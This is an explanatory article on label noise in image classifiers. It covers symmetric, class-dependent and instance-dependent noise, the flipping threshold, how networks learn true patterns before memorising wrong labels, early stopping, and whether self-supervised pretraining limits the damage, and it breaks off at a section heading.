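# Label Noise in Supervised Training and Whether Self-Supervised Pretraining Avoids the Damage

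## Label noise, supervised training and label-free pretraining

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a dataset, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" or a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia labelled "healthy". The images are unaffected. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually learns from labelled examples and loses accuracy as the noise rate (η), the fraction of training labels that are wrong, rises. A neural network can also learn much about images without labels, by solving puzzles made from the images alone. This is called self-supervised pretraining, and wrong labels cannot corrupt it because it uses no labels. Does learning features this way avoid the harm that wrong labels do to a classifier?

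Self-supervised pretraining cannot avoid all the damage from label noise, because a network that has learned to separate cats from dogs may still need labels to name them. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) directly tested whether pretraining helps. They pretrained a network on the training images without labels, trained it on the same images with noisy labels, and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. Reading such experiments takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic, partly because two papers can report the same noise rate for datasets with quite different numbers of wrong labels.

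### How a wrong label acts on a network

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the head, usually a single layer, turns the features into one score per class, z₁ to z_K for K classes. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Supervised training compares these probabilities with the label y, usually through the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the labelled class (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*). The loss is close to zero when p_y is near one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. After each small batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights of both parts slightly to lower the loss. One full pass through the training set is an epoch.

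The loss formula treats right and wrong labels the same way. Suppose the network gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". The loss is 0.02 if the label is "cat" and 4.6 if it is "dog". The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for the others, so the correct label raises the cat score with a strength of 0.02, while the wrong one lowers it with a strength of 0.98. For this image, which the network already classifies correctly, the wrong label's effect on the cat score is almost fifty times as strong as the correct label's. The gradient also passes back through the head into the encoder, so wrong labels can spoil the features as well as the final decision. Given enough epochs, a large network will fit many wrong labels individually, which is known as memorisation.

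### Where wrong labels come from

Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, list the common sources of label noise: non-expert workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, labels taken from the text around a web image, cases that even specialists find hard to label, and deliberate sabotage. The studies they surveyed report noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real-world datasets. For medical data, Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, identify two more sources: software that extracts diagnoses from written test reports, and considerable disagreement among expert annotators.

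Even the standard benchmarks contain label errors. ImageNet-1k, the most widely used test of image recognition, has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The original label typically came from the search query used to find the image. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others are harder to spot, such as a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper", an almost identical snake. The team confirmed that error by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

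The measured rate of wrong labels depends on who relabels the images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of labels in the ImageNet validation set are wrong according to the new annotation and 15.7% according to an earlier one. The two annotations agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. Guo puts the rate at 0.8% for the test set of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, based on about 50 human votes per image. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gave lower estimates of 5.83% for ImageNet and 0.54% for CIFAR-10. These figures are lower bounds because people checked only the images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious.

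CIFAR-10 has few enough label errors that most experimenters treat its labels as correct and deliberately corrupt a chosen share of the training labels. They leave the test labels unchanged so they can still measure true accuracy.

### Symmetric, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

A transition matrix describes such corruption. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j, so each row adds up to one and the diagonal holds the share of each class that is labeled correctly. Under symmetric noise with K classes and noise rate η, errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, so the diagonal entries are 1 − η and every other entry is η/(K − 1). With four classes (cat, dog, deer, truck) and a noise rate of 30%, the row for cats is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1.

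Class-dependent noise, which many papers call asymmetric, mislabels examples mostly as particular classes, usually similar ones. In the extreme case, every mislabelled cat is labelled a dog and the row is 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0. Experimenters who want to imitate human mistakes more closely on CIFAR-10 use a short list of such confusions. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022), for instance, relabels cats as dogs, deer as horses and birds as airplanes.

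Symmetric and class-dependent noise give every image in a class the same chance of being mislabeled. Under instance-dependent noise, that chance varies from image to image, as it does when annotators make more mistakes on blurred or ambiguous pictures. No single matrix can describe this noise because each image has its own set of label probabilities. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) describes a way to produce it by training a network on clean labels, using its softmax probabilities to find the images that most resemble another class, and relabeling them as that class. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a network trained with 45% of its labels wrong reached 88% accuracy on clean test images with symmetric noise, 86% with class-dependent noise, and 67% with instance-dependent noise.

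### The flipping threshold

Why can a network do so well when nearly half its labels are wrong? Under symmetric noise the wrong labels scatter, and the true class remains the most common label for its own examples. It keeps a share of 1 − η, while each rival gets η/(K − 1). The true class leads as long as

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which is the same as η < (K − 1)/K.

For ten classes the limit is 90%, and for ImageNet's thousand it is 99.9%. Khanal and colleagues call this limit the flipping threshold. They take it from Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, who call it the tipping point and derive it for an ideal classifier, one that knows the exact probability of every label for every input. Their derivation also covers ambiguous images. If an image belongs to class k with probability m_k, the probability that its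 noisy label is k comes to

m_k · (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) + η/(K − 1).

Every class is shrunk and shifted in the same way, so the ranking of the classes stays the same until the bracket reaches zero, which again happens at η = (K − 1)/K. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) derives the same limit separately, by proving that certain loss functions tolerate symmetric noise below it.

If the errors from each class spread over only s other classes, the threshold drops to s/(s + 1), however many classes the dataset has. With s = 1 it is one half, because if most cats are labelled "dog", the best guess for a cat is "dog". Oyen and colleagues saw the sharp drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 with CleanLab, a method that removes suspect examples before training. When all errors went to one class, accuracy fell from 83% at a noise rate of 40% to 22% at 60%. When the errors spread over five classes, which puts the threshold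 at 83%, accuracy fell only from 87% to 82%.

For ambiguous images, though, the limit can be lower than one half. If a share η of cats are labeled "dog" but dogs are always labeled correctly, a picture that is 60% likely to be a cat gets the label "cat" with probability 0.6(1 − η) and "dog" with probability 0.4 + 0.6η. These are equal at a noise rate of one in six, and above that rate "dog" is the more likely label. Instance-dependent noise has no safe overall rate, because a rate of 10% could mean that one tenth of the images are always mislabeled. In simulations with synthetic points, Oyen and colleagues found that the most damaging arrangement of noise markedly lowered accuracy at rates of 10% and 20%.

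Real networks do worse than the ideal classifier even under symmetric noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy. Its accuracy fell from 93.5% with clean labels to 69.7% at a noise rate of 40% and 32.6% at 80%, although both rates are below the 90% threshold. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a threshold of 99%, a larger network's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 14.7% at a noise rate of 80%. Khanal and colleagues found the same early decline in medical images and hypothesized that wrong labels corrupt the features a network learns. The threshold assumes that the classifier can recover the right probabilities from the input, which a network may be unable to do with corrupted features. If the hypothesis is right, an encoder that learned its features without labels should bring a network closer to the theoretical limit.

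### Two meanings of "80% noise"

Experimenters make symmetric noise in two ways. Some replace each selected label with a different class, so every replacement is an error. Others redraw each selected label at random from all K classes, so on average one redraw in K lands on the true class. In *NLNL*, Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019) call the first method symm-exc, because it excludes the true class, and the second symm-inc, because it includes it. Lemire Paquin and colleagues give η = p(K − 1)/K as the share of all labels that are wrong after a share p is redrawn.

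With ten classes and a nominal noise rate of 80%, replacing the selected labels with wrong ones leaves 20% of a class's labels correct and assigns 8.9% to each other class. Redrawing the selected labels uniformly from all ten classes leaves 28% correct and assigns 8% to each other class, so only 72% of the labels are wrong.

| Nominal rate, ten classes | Replaced by a wrong class: true class / each rival | Redrawn from all ten: true class / each rival | Redrawn from all ten: labels really wrong |
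|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% / 2.2% | 82% / 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% / 5.6% | 55% / 5% | 45% |
| 80% | 20% / 8.9% | 28% / 8% | 72% |
| 90% | 10% / 10% | 19% / 9% | 81% |

In the last row, replacing 90% of the labels with wrong ones makes all ten labels equally common within each true class, so no method can learn anything from them. Redrawing 90% at random from all ten classes still leaves the true label about twice as common as any other.

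*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) tests its noise-handling method under both conventions with the same type of network. On CIFAR-10 at a nominal noise rate of 80%, the method reached 93.2% accuracy with redrawn labels and 79.8% with replaced ones. On CIFAR-100, where redrawing 80% of the labels makes 79.2% of them wrong, the two scores were 60.2% and 60.0%. The convention can therefore be ignored when there are many classes, but with ten classes and heavy noise it can affect accuracy more than the choice of method does.

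### Learning features without labels

Self-supervised pretraining needs a task whose right answer comes from the images themselves. There are several families.

Contrastive methods compare images with one another. SimCLR makes two altered views of each picture by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it, then trains the encoder to produce similar features for views of the same picture and dissimilar features for views of different pictures. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is −log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ)], where s measures how similar two sets of features are and τ is a constant. This is cross-entropy with the identity of the partner view as the label, which is always known because the program made both views. MoCo works on the same principle but keeps a queue of features from earlier batches, computed by a slowly changing copy of the encoder, so that it can compare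 each image with many others without very large batches.

An encoder trained only to make two views of an image agree could succeed by giving every image the same features. Contrastive methods prevent this by pushing the features of different images apart. Barlow Twins, a redundancy-reduction method, instead measures how strongly each feature of the first view correlates with each feature of the second across a batch. Training pushes the correlation between a feature and its own counterpart towards one and all other correlations towards zero, so the features have to vary between images and cannot duplicate each other.

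DINO uses self-distillation, in which a network learns from a copy of itself. A "student" network receives one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives another crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Masked autoencoders (MAE) instead learn by reconstruction. Most of the image, typically three quarters, is hidden, and the network fills in the missing pixels.

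The oldest family uses pretext tasks, which are made-up classification problems. In the best-known one, the program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle, which is difficult without some information about what the object is and its usual orientation.

With any of these methods, the pretrained encoder is the same whether the class labels are perfect or random. Szczecina and colleagues used in-domain pretraining, which trains the encoder on the same images that will later appear with their labels. Many practitioners instead download an encoder that someone else pretrained on a large outside collection.

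### Frozen and trainable encoders

The second stage uses the labels, mainly through linear probing or full fine-tuning. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a new head on the labels, so wrong labels can misplace the boundaries between classes but cannot change the features. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, which lets the encoder adapt to the task but also lets wrong labels affect its features, as in ordinary supervised training.

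Szczecina and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, using downloaded weights from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. With clean labels, fine-tuning reached 96.8% accuracy and the linear probe 94.4%. With 40% of the labels wrong, fine-tuning reached 92.9% and the probe 92.6%, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Fine-tuning lost 3.8 points to the noise and the probe lost 1.9. The experiment used a single dataset and only ten epochs of training, but the results fit the idea that a frozen encoder is somewhat less accurate with clean labels but loses less accuracy when labels are wrong.

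### Peak and final accuracy

A network trained on noisy labels often improves and then gets worse, so its accuracy depends on when it is measured. Peak accuracy is the best score on clean test images at any point in training. Final accuracy is the score at the end, which Li and colleagues average over the last ten epochs and Khanal and colleagues over the last five. For plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels redrawn, Li and colleagues report a peak of 86.8% and a final score of 82.7%. With 80% redrawn, the peak is 62.9% and the final score is 26.1%.

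Peak accuracy overstates how well a method would do in practice, because finding the peak requires clean labels, which someone with only a noisy dataset doesn't have. Testing on a held-out part of that dataset may not help. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, the network trained with 45% instance-dependent noise scored 80% on held-out images with the same kind of label noise and 67% on images with clean labels. The network trained with symmetric noise scored 48% on the noisy images and 88% on the clean ones. Choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on noisy labels would therefore have favored the one that did worse on clean labels.

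## Networks that learn the true pattern first and the wrong labels later

Three experiments, published between 2016 and 2020, explain why accuracy on clean test images peaks during training and then falls. Large networks can fit any labels, even random ones, but they fit real patterns sooner. On a partly mislabelled dataset, they first predict the true class of many mislabelled images and later switch to the wrong label.

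### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so the labels had no relation to the images. They kept the networks and training settings the same. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.6 million adjustable weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test set, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set but scored 85.8% on the test set. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes.

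One explanation for why neural networks succeed had been that training in practice restricts them to fairly simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment undermines this idea, since a network restricted to simple rules would have failed to fit random training labels. With common safeguards against overfitting switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels, although AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when training penalised large weights.

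Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks had therefore learned enough of the true pattern to beat chance on new images, and had also memorised the random labels. The final scores are not enough to determine which they learned first.

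### Real patterns before random ones

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks fit real and random data over time. In one test, they trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it consistently got many examples right and others wrong. With random labels or random inputs, the examples differed much less in difficulty. If the network had stored each real example separately, all of them would have been about equally hard, so the easy examples are a sign that it was using patterns shared by many images.

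They also measured how complicated the network's class boundaries were. For each validation image, they searched for a change in pixel values of at most 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 255, that would alter the predicted class. The critical sample ratio is the share of images for which such a change exists, and a high ratio means that boundaries run close to many images. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest, while the critical sample ratio rose steeply. Fairly simple boundaries are enough to fit the true pattern, but the network has to bend them around individual images to fit the wrong labels.

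Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, slowed memorisation of random labels more than the other safeguards they tried, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

### From the true class to the wrong label

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. They redrew 40% of the labels at random from all ten classes, which made about 36% of all labels wrong. At each stage of training, they checked whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong label or some other class for each mislabelled training image. Early in training, it predicted the true class for many of these images, even though it had seen only the wrong label for them. Later it predicted the wrong labels.

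Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, timed the same sequence on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. They replaced 40% of the training labels with wrong ones. After five epochs, the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images and the wrong label for at most 3%. It had memorised half of the wrong labels by about epoch 20 and 98% by epoch 200. Its accuracy on clean test images peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and then fell to 65.9% by the end of training.

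### The gradient account

The cross-entropy loss explains this order. With y as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, its slope with respect to the scores is simply p − y, the prediction minus the label. The gradient for the weights is

∇L = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ),

where Jᵢ describes how the scores for image i change with the weights. Label noise enters only through y.

In a ten-class dataset with 40% symmetric noise, 60% of the cats are labelled correctly and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine classes. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so a correctly labelled cat pushes the cat score up with a strength of 0.9 and a mislabelled cat pushes it down with a strength of 0.1. The average push on the cat score is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5 upwards. The average push on each of the other nine scores is about 0.06 downwards, because each class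 receives only a ninth of the wrong labels. Cats also look alike, so a weight change that raises the cat score for one raises it for most, including the mislabelled ones.

Suppose the network now gives every cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat". The correct labels push the cat score up with a total strength of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the wrong labels push it down with 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. These cancel, so the network can reduce the loss further only by telling individual cats apart, for example by a shadow or an odd group of pixels. As it does so, its predictions for the correctly labelled cats approach certainty and their gradients shrink. If it gives those cats a probability of 0.95 and the mislabelled ones 0.5, the correct labels contribute 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the wrong ones 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The wrong labels then supply most of the gradient until the network has fitted them too.

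Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier. The data come from two round clouds of points in p dimensions, one centred at v and the other at −v. There are n examples, and each label is redrawn at random with probability Δ. The theorem requires the clouds to be compact enough and the ratio p/n to lie between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. As n and p grow, the probability that gradient descent passes through two phases approaches one. Up to some time T, the updates correlate well with v, the direction that separates the true classes, and at T the classifier predicts the true classes of the mislabelled examples more accurately than it did at the start. Over the same period, the gap between the predicted probability and the given label shrinks for correctly labelled examples and grows for mislabelled ones. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label,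 because a space with so many dimensions has many directions at right angles to v that it can use to fit individual examples. The sequence does not depend on depth, since a linear classifier has no hidden layers.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has one patch with the class signal and another with only random noise. At the end of the first stage of training, the network classifies every training example by its true class, even if its label is wrong. By the time the loss has converged, the network has fitted a constant share of the wrong labels by using the noise patches in those examples. Test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' noise rates. The theorem proves this bound only for test inputs that reuse noise patches from the training set, which correspond to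 new images that share irrelevant details with the training images.

Some networks learn the wrong labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and computed each update from the whole training set instead of a small batch. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. A three-layer network on MNIST showed a similar order. The paper's explanation is that, from the start of training, a mislabelled example can have a larger effect on the network's weights than a correctly labelled one. The network learns the correct labels first only if the effects of the correctly labelled examples combine well enough to make up for this.

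### Changing the gradient to prevent memorisation

If shrinking gradients from correct labels cause memorisation, keeping those gradients large should prevent it. Liu and colleagues tested this with early-learning regularisation (ELR), which adds a term to the loss:

L_ELR = L_CE + (λ/n) Σᵢ log(1 − ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩).

L_CE is the cross-entropy, λ sets the strength of the new term, and tᵢ is a running average of the network's past predictions for image i. When the current prediction pᵢ agrees with the earlier ones, the product ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩ is large and the logarithm lowers the loss.

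The gradient for each image becomes p − y + λg. If the earlier predictions favour the true class, the entry of g for that class is negative, which raises the class's score. For a correctly labelled image, this replaces the upward push from p − y, which has faded. For a mislabelled image, it counteracts p − y, which pushes the true class's score down.

On CIFAR-10, ELR raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% of the labels redrawn, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% redrawn. Under class-dependent noise at a rate of 40%, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.1%. These results support the gradient account, since the new term needs no information about which labels are wrong. The term does need early predictions to be mostly right, because it would preserve early mistakes in the same way. ELR+ is a fuller training method built around the same term.

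### Two reference points for accuracy

Two reference points help judge how far accuracy should fall under symmetric noise at a rate η below the flipping threshold. With unlimited data, a model that predicts the most frequent label for each kind of image loses no accuracy, because the most frequent label is still the true one. A model that reproduces the distribution of the labels, including the mistakes, is right on clean test images with a probability of about 1 − η.

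A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how a model's accuracy can end up at 1 − η. It stores the training set and gives each new image the label of the most similar stored one. If that neighbour belongs to the same class, its label is wrong with probability η, and the classifier copies any error to the new image.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, argue that large networks trained to convergence behave in this way. In their account, the probability that the network predicts class j for a new image of class i equals T_ij, the corresponding entry of the transition matrix. On clean test labels, this gives 1 − η. They also derived the score against test labels that are as noisy as the training labels. Prediction and label then agree if both are right, with probability (1 − η)², or if both are wrong in the same way,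 with probability η²/(K − 1) under symmetric noise. The total is

(1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1).

This is lower than 1 − η at any noise rate below the flipping threshold, because the test labels now contain mistakes too, and these rarely match the network's mistakes.

The table compares Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST measurements with both formulas. Peak and final accuracy were measured on clean test labels, and the last two columns are calculated for ten classes.

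| Noise rate | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | 1 − η (clean test labels) | Chen and colleagues' formula (equally noisy test labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 80% | 64.4% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 60% | 37.8% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 40% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 20% | 11.1% |

Up to a noise rate of 60%, the network's score peaks during training within four points of its score with clean labels. By the end of training, it is within six points of 1 − η in every noisy run. Li and colleagues' final scores with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 are also close to 1 − η, at 82.7% with 18% of the labels actually wrong and 26.1% with 72% wrong. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label with a wrong one, the network scored 0.5%, far below chance.

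Chen and colleagues checked their formula by training ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, on one half of a corrupted CIFAR-10 and testing it on the other half. The test scores followed the predicted curve closely, with a few slightly below it. They agreed with the formula even when the network had not memorised all its training labels. At a noise rate of 80%, it fitted only 40% of them because random cropping and flipping kept changing the images.

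The two kinds of test score are easy to confuse. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations*, prove that symmetric noise makes the error on noisy labels a straight-line function of the error on clean ones. In terms of accuracy, the line is

A_noisy = A_clean · (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) + η/(K − 1).

Setting A_clean to 1 − η gives Chen and colleagues' formula, and setting it to 1 gives A_noisy = 1 − η. At a noise rate of 40%, a classifier that scores 60% is therefore perfect if the test labels are equally noisy, but reproduces the label noise if they are clean.

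### Three kinds of damage

Wrong labels can reduce accuracy by leaving fewer correct labels to learn from, by being memorised, and by corrupting the features in the encoder.

Discarding every wrong label would still leave fewer images to train on. A set of 50,000 images with 40% of its labels wrong has 30,000 correct ones. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, give a rough idea of how much a smaller training set lowers accuracy at that nominal noise rate. They held back part of CIFAR-10 to decide when to stop training. Plain cross-entropy reached 80.3% accuracy with 5% held back and 77.4% with 30% held back. A larger held-out set makes the choice of stopping point more precise, so the three-point drop probably comes from training on about a quarter fewer images. The size of the drop also depends on the size of the full set.

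Memorisation accounts for most of the fall from peak to final accuracy, a fall of over 30 points in the MNIST run with 40% noise. It also affects images whose labels are correct. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, after test accuracy had peaked, the network's predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled training images became inconsistent from one epoch to the next.

However, memorising wrong labels does not always do harm. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. After 4,000 steps, the models gave the true sum for nearly all of the mislabelled problems. They later memorised the wrong answers but remained almost perfect on new problems. The errors stayed confined to the mislabelled problems, unlike in the image experiments.

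It is unclear whether a smaller network would do better by memorising less. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and symmetric noise above a certain rate, a larger family of models has a worse upper bound on its error than a smaller one. A worse bound does not mean the actual error is higher, and the experiments by Arpit and colleagues do not show this pattern. On MNIST, networks trained on noisy data had to be larger to reach the best validation accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 with random labels, size made no noticeable difference.

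Feature damage is the hardest of the three to measure, and it is unclear how much the encoder is damaged. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes evidence that memorisation happens in the last few layers, and other evidence that layers throughout the network contribute. Baygorrea and Gomes cite work by Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) in which networks that had memorised shuffled labels could still hold information about the true classes in their inner layers. If that is common, the encoder may be less damaged than the final accuracy suggests.

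Accuracy curves alone cannot show how much label noise has damaged a network's features. The fall after the peak combines the effect of memorisation with that of any feature damage late in training, and a low peak could come from poor features or from too few correct labels. An encoder pretrained without labels starts with features undamaged by wrong labels, but pretraining does not supply the missing correct ones.

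### Early stopping

The simplest remedy for memorisation is to stop training when accuracy is near its peak. On MNIST with 40% noise, this would have given 96.5% accuracy instead of 65.9%. Accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, so there was time to stop. Early stopping depends on such a gap, and it helps much less when a network fits the wrong labels first, as in the modular arithmetic experiments.

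The peak is harder to find without clean labels. Stopping when the training loss levels off works poorly because memorisation keeps reducing that loss. In tests by Baygorrea and Gomes, this rule came 12 points short of the best epoch at 20% noise and 65 points short at 80%, almost as bad as never stopping early.

Held-out images with noisy labels work much better under symmetric noise. Below the flipping threshold, accuracy on noisy labels rises linearly with accuracy on clean labels, so the epoch that scores best on a large enough noisy set is also the best on clean labels. But the slope decreases as noise increases. With ten classes and 80% noise it is one ninth, so a nine-point difference in clean accuracy appears as one point on the noisy labels, which chance can easily hide in a small sample. Baygorrea and Gomes found that choosing the epoch with 500 noisy images lowered accuracy by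 0.4 to 0.5 points at noise rates of up to 60% and by 3.8 points at 80%. With 5,000 images, the drop at 80% noise was only 0.8 points. They took these images from the test set, whereas someone with a single noisy dataset would have to take them from the training data.

Yuan and colleagues' method, Label Wave, chooses when to stop training without a held-out set. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch and averages the count over the last few epochs. The count falls while the network learns the true pattern and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, so the method keeps the network saved when the average reaches its first minimum. On CIFAR-10 with a nominal noise rate of 40%, Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the best result using a held-out set. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the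 best epoch's at symmetric and instance-dependent noise rates from 20% to 80%, and on a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% real human errors.

Under class-dependent noise, accuracy on noisy labels is no longer a linear function of true accuracy, so the best epoch may not score highest on a noisy validation set. The measured losses were still small. When Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled up to 40% of each class as the next class in the list, choosing the epoch with 1,000 noisy validation images lost 0.7 to 2.0 points of accuracy on average, and choosing it with Label Wave lost 0.9 to 1.7 points.

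Measurements from early training may predict how much a network will memorise. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) used 14 measurements from epochs 1 to 15 to predict memorisation after epoch 35. Across 100 runs on five datasets with 40% noise, the predictions scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single measurement, which scored 0.88, was the slope of the gap between a network's fit to the noisy labels and its fit to the true ones. Someone with only a noisy dataset could not calculate that gap directly.

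Even stopping at the best epoch, the most any stopping rule can achieve, leaves the other kinds of damage. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the best epoch scored 37.5% at a nominal symmetric noise rate of 80%. Under instance-dependent noise, it scored 84.3% at a rate of 20%, 64.7% at 50% and 20.6% at 80%.

A single stopping point also applies to every image, although networks learn some correctly labelled images late. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, point out that images close to a class boundary can look like mislabelled ones during training. Stopping before the network fits the wrong labels can therefore prevent it from learning these images. Their method uses Label Wave's first minimum only to choose a starting network. It then continues training with a separate weight for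 each image, based on the number of epochs in which the network's prediction disagreed with the label.

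## How many correct labels a noisy training set needs

Mislabeling 40% of 50,000 images adds 20,000 wrong labels and removes 20,000 correct ones, so the resulting fall in accuracy does not show which change did more harm. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) separated the two effects in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by keeping every correct label and adding wrong ones.

### Adding wrong labels without removing correct ones

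"Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise" reports experiments that added, for each correctly labelled example, α examples with labels drawn at random from all the classes. At α = 100 on MNIST, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them were random. A four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. On CIFAR-10 at α = 10, a 101-layer network reached 85%. On ImageNet at α = 5, an 18-layer network reached 70% top-5 accuracy, meaning the true class was among its five best guesses for 70% of images. Larger networks were more robust to the noise. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, scored 40% on MNIST at α = 100.

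With K classes, the noise rate in this design is η = [α/(1 + α)] · [(K − 1)/K], which gives 89% for the MNIST set, 82% for CIFAR-10 and 83% for ImageNet. All three are below the flipping threshold, though MNIST is only about one percentage point below its limit of 90%.

The design also made memorisation harder. Each image appeared once with its correct label and α times with a random one, so at α = 100 a network that gives one answer per image cannot fit all 101 conflicting labels. Rolnick and colleagues therefore tested whether the repetition mattered. Using 2,500 correct labels from MNIST, they attached the random labels either to the same images or to new ones, and accuracy was almost identical. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this test had far fewer than 100 new images for every correct label.

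To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one (α = 10), and about 10,000 when there were 50 (α = 50). The full training sets therefore had about 22,000 and 510,000 examples. Accuracy was poor with fewer correct labels and soon levelled off with more. Given enough data, the networks reached similar accuracy at different noise levels.

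These results are compatible with the large losses in other experiments, most of which keep the size of the training set fixed. At α = 10, CIFAR-10's 50,000 images become 550,000 labelled examples, which include all 50,000 original labels and about 50,000 more that are correct by chance. A fixed set of 50,000 with the same noise rate has only about 9,000 correct labels. When Li and colleagues redrew 80% of CIFAR-10's labels, which corresponds to α = 4, plain cross-entropy peaked at 62.9%, 22 points below the result of Rolnick and colleagues at α = 10, even though a larger share of the labels was correct. The networks differed, so the gap is only a rough guide, but Rolnick and colleagues likewise concluded that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. They also noted that clean labels are always better than noisy ones when the number of examples is the same.

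### Why random errors cancel

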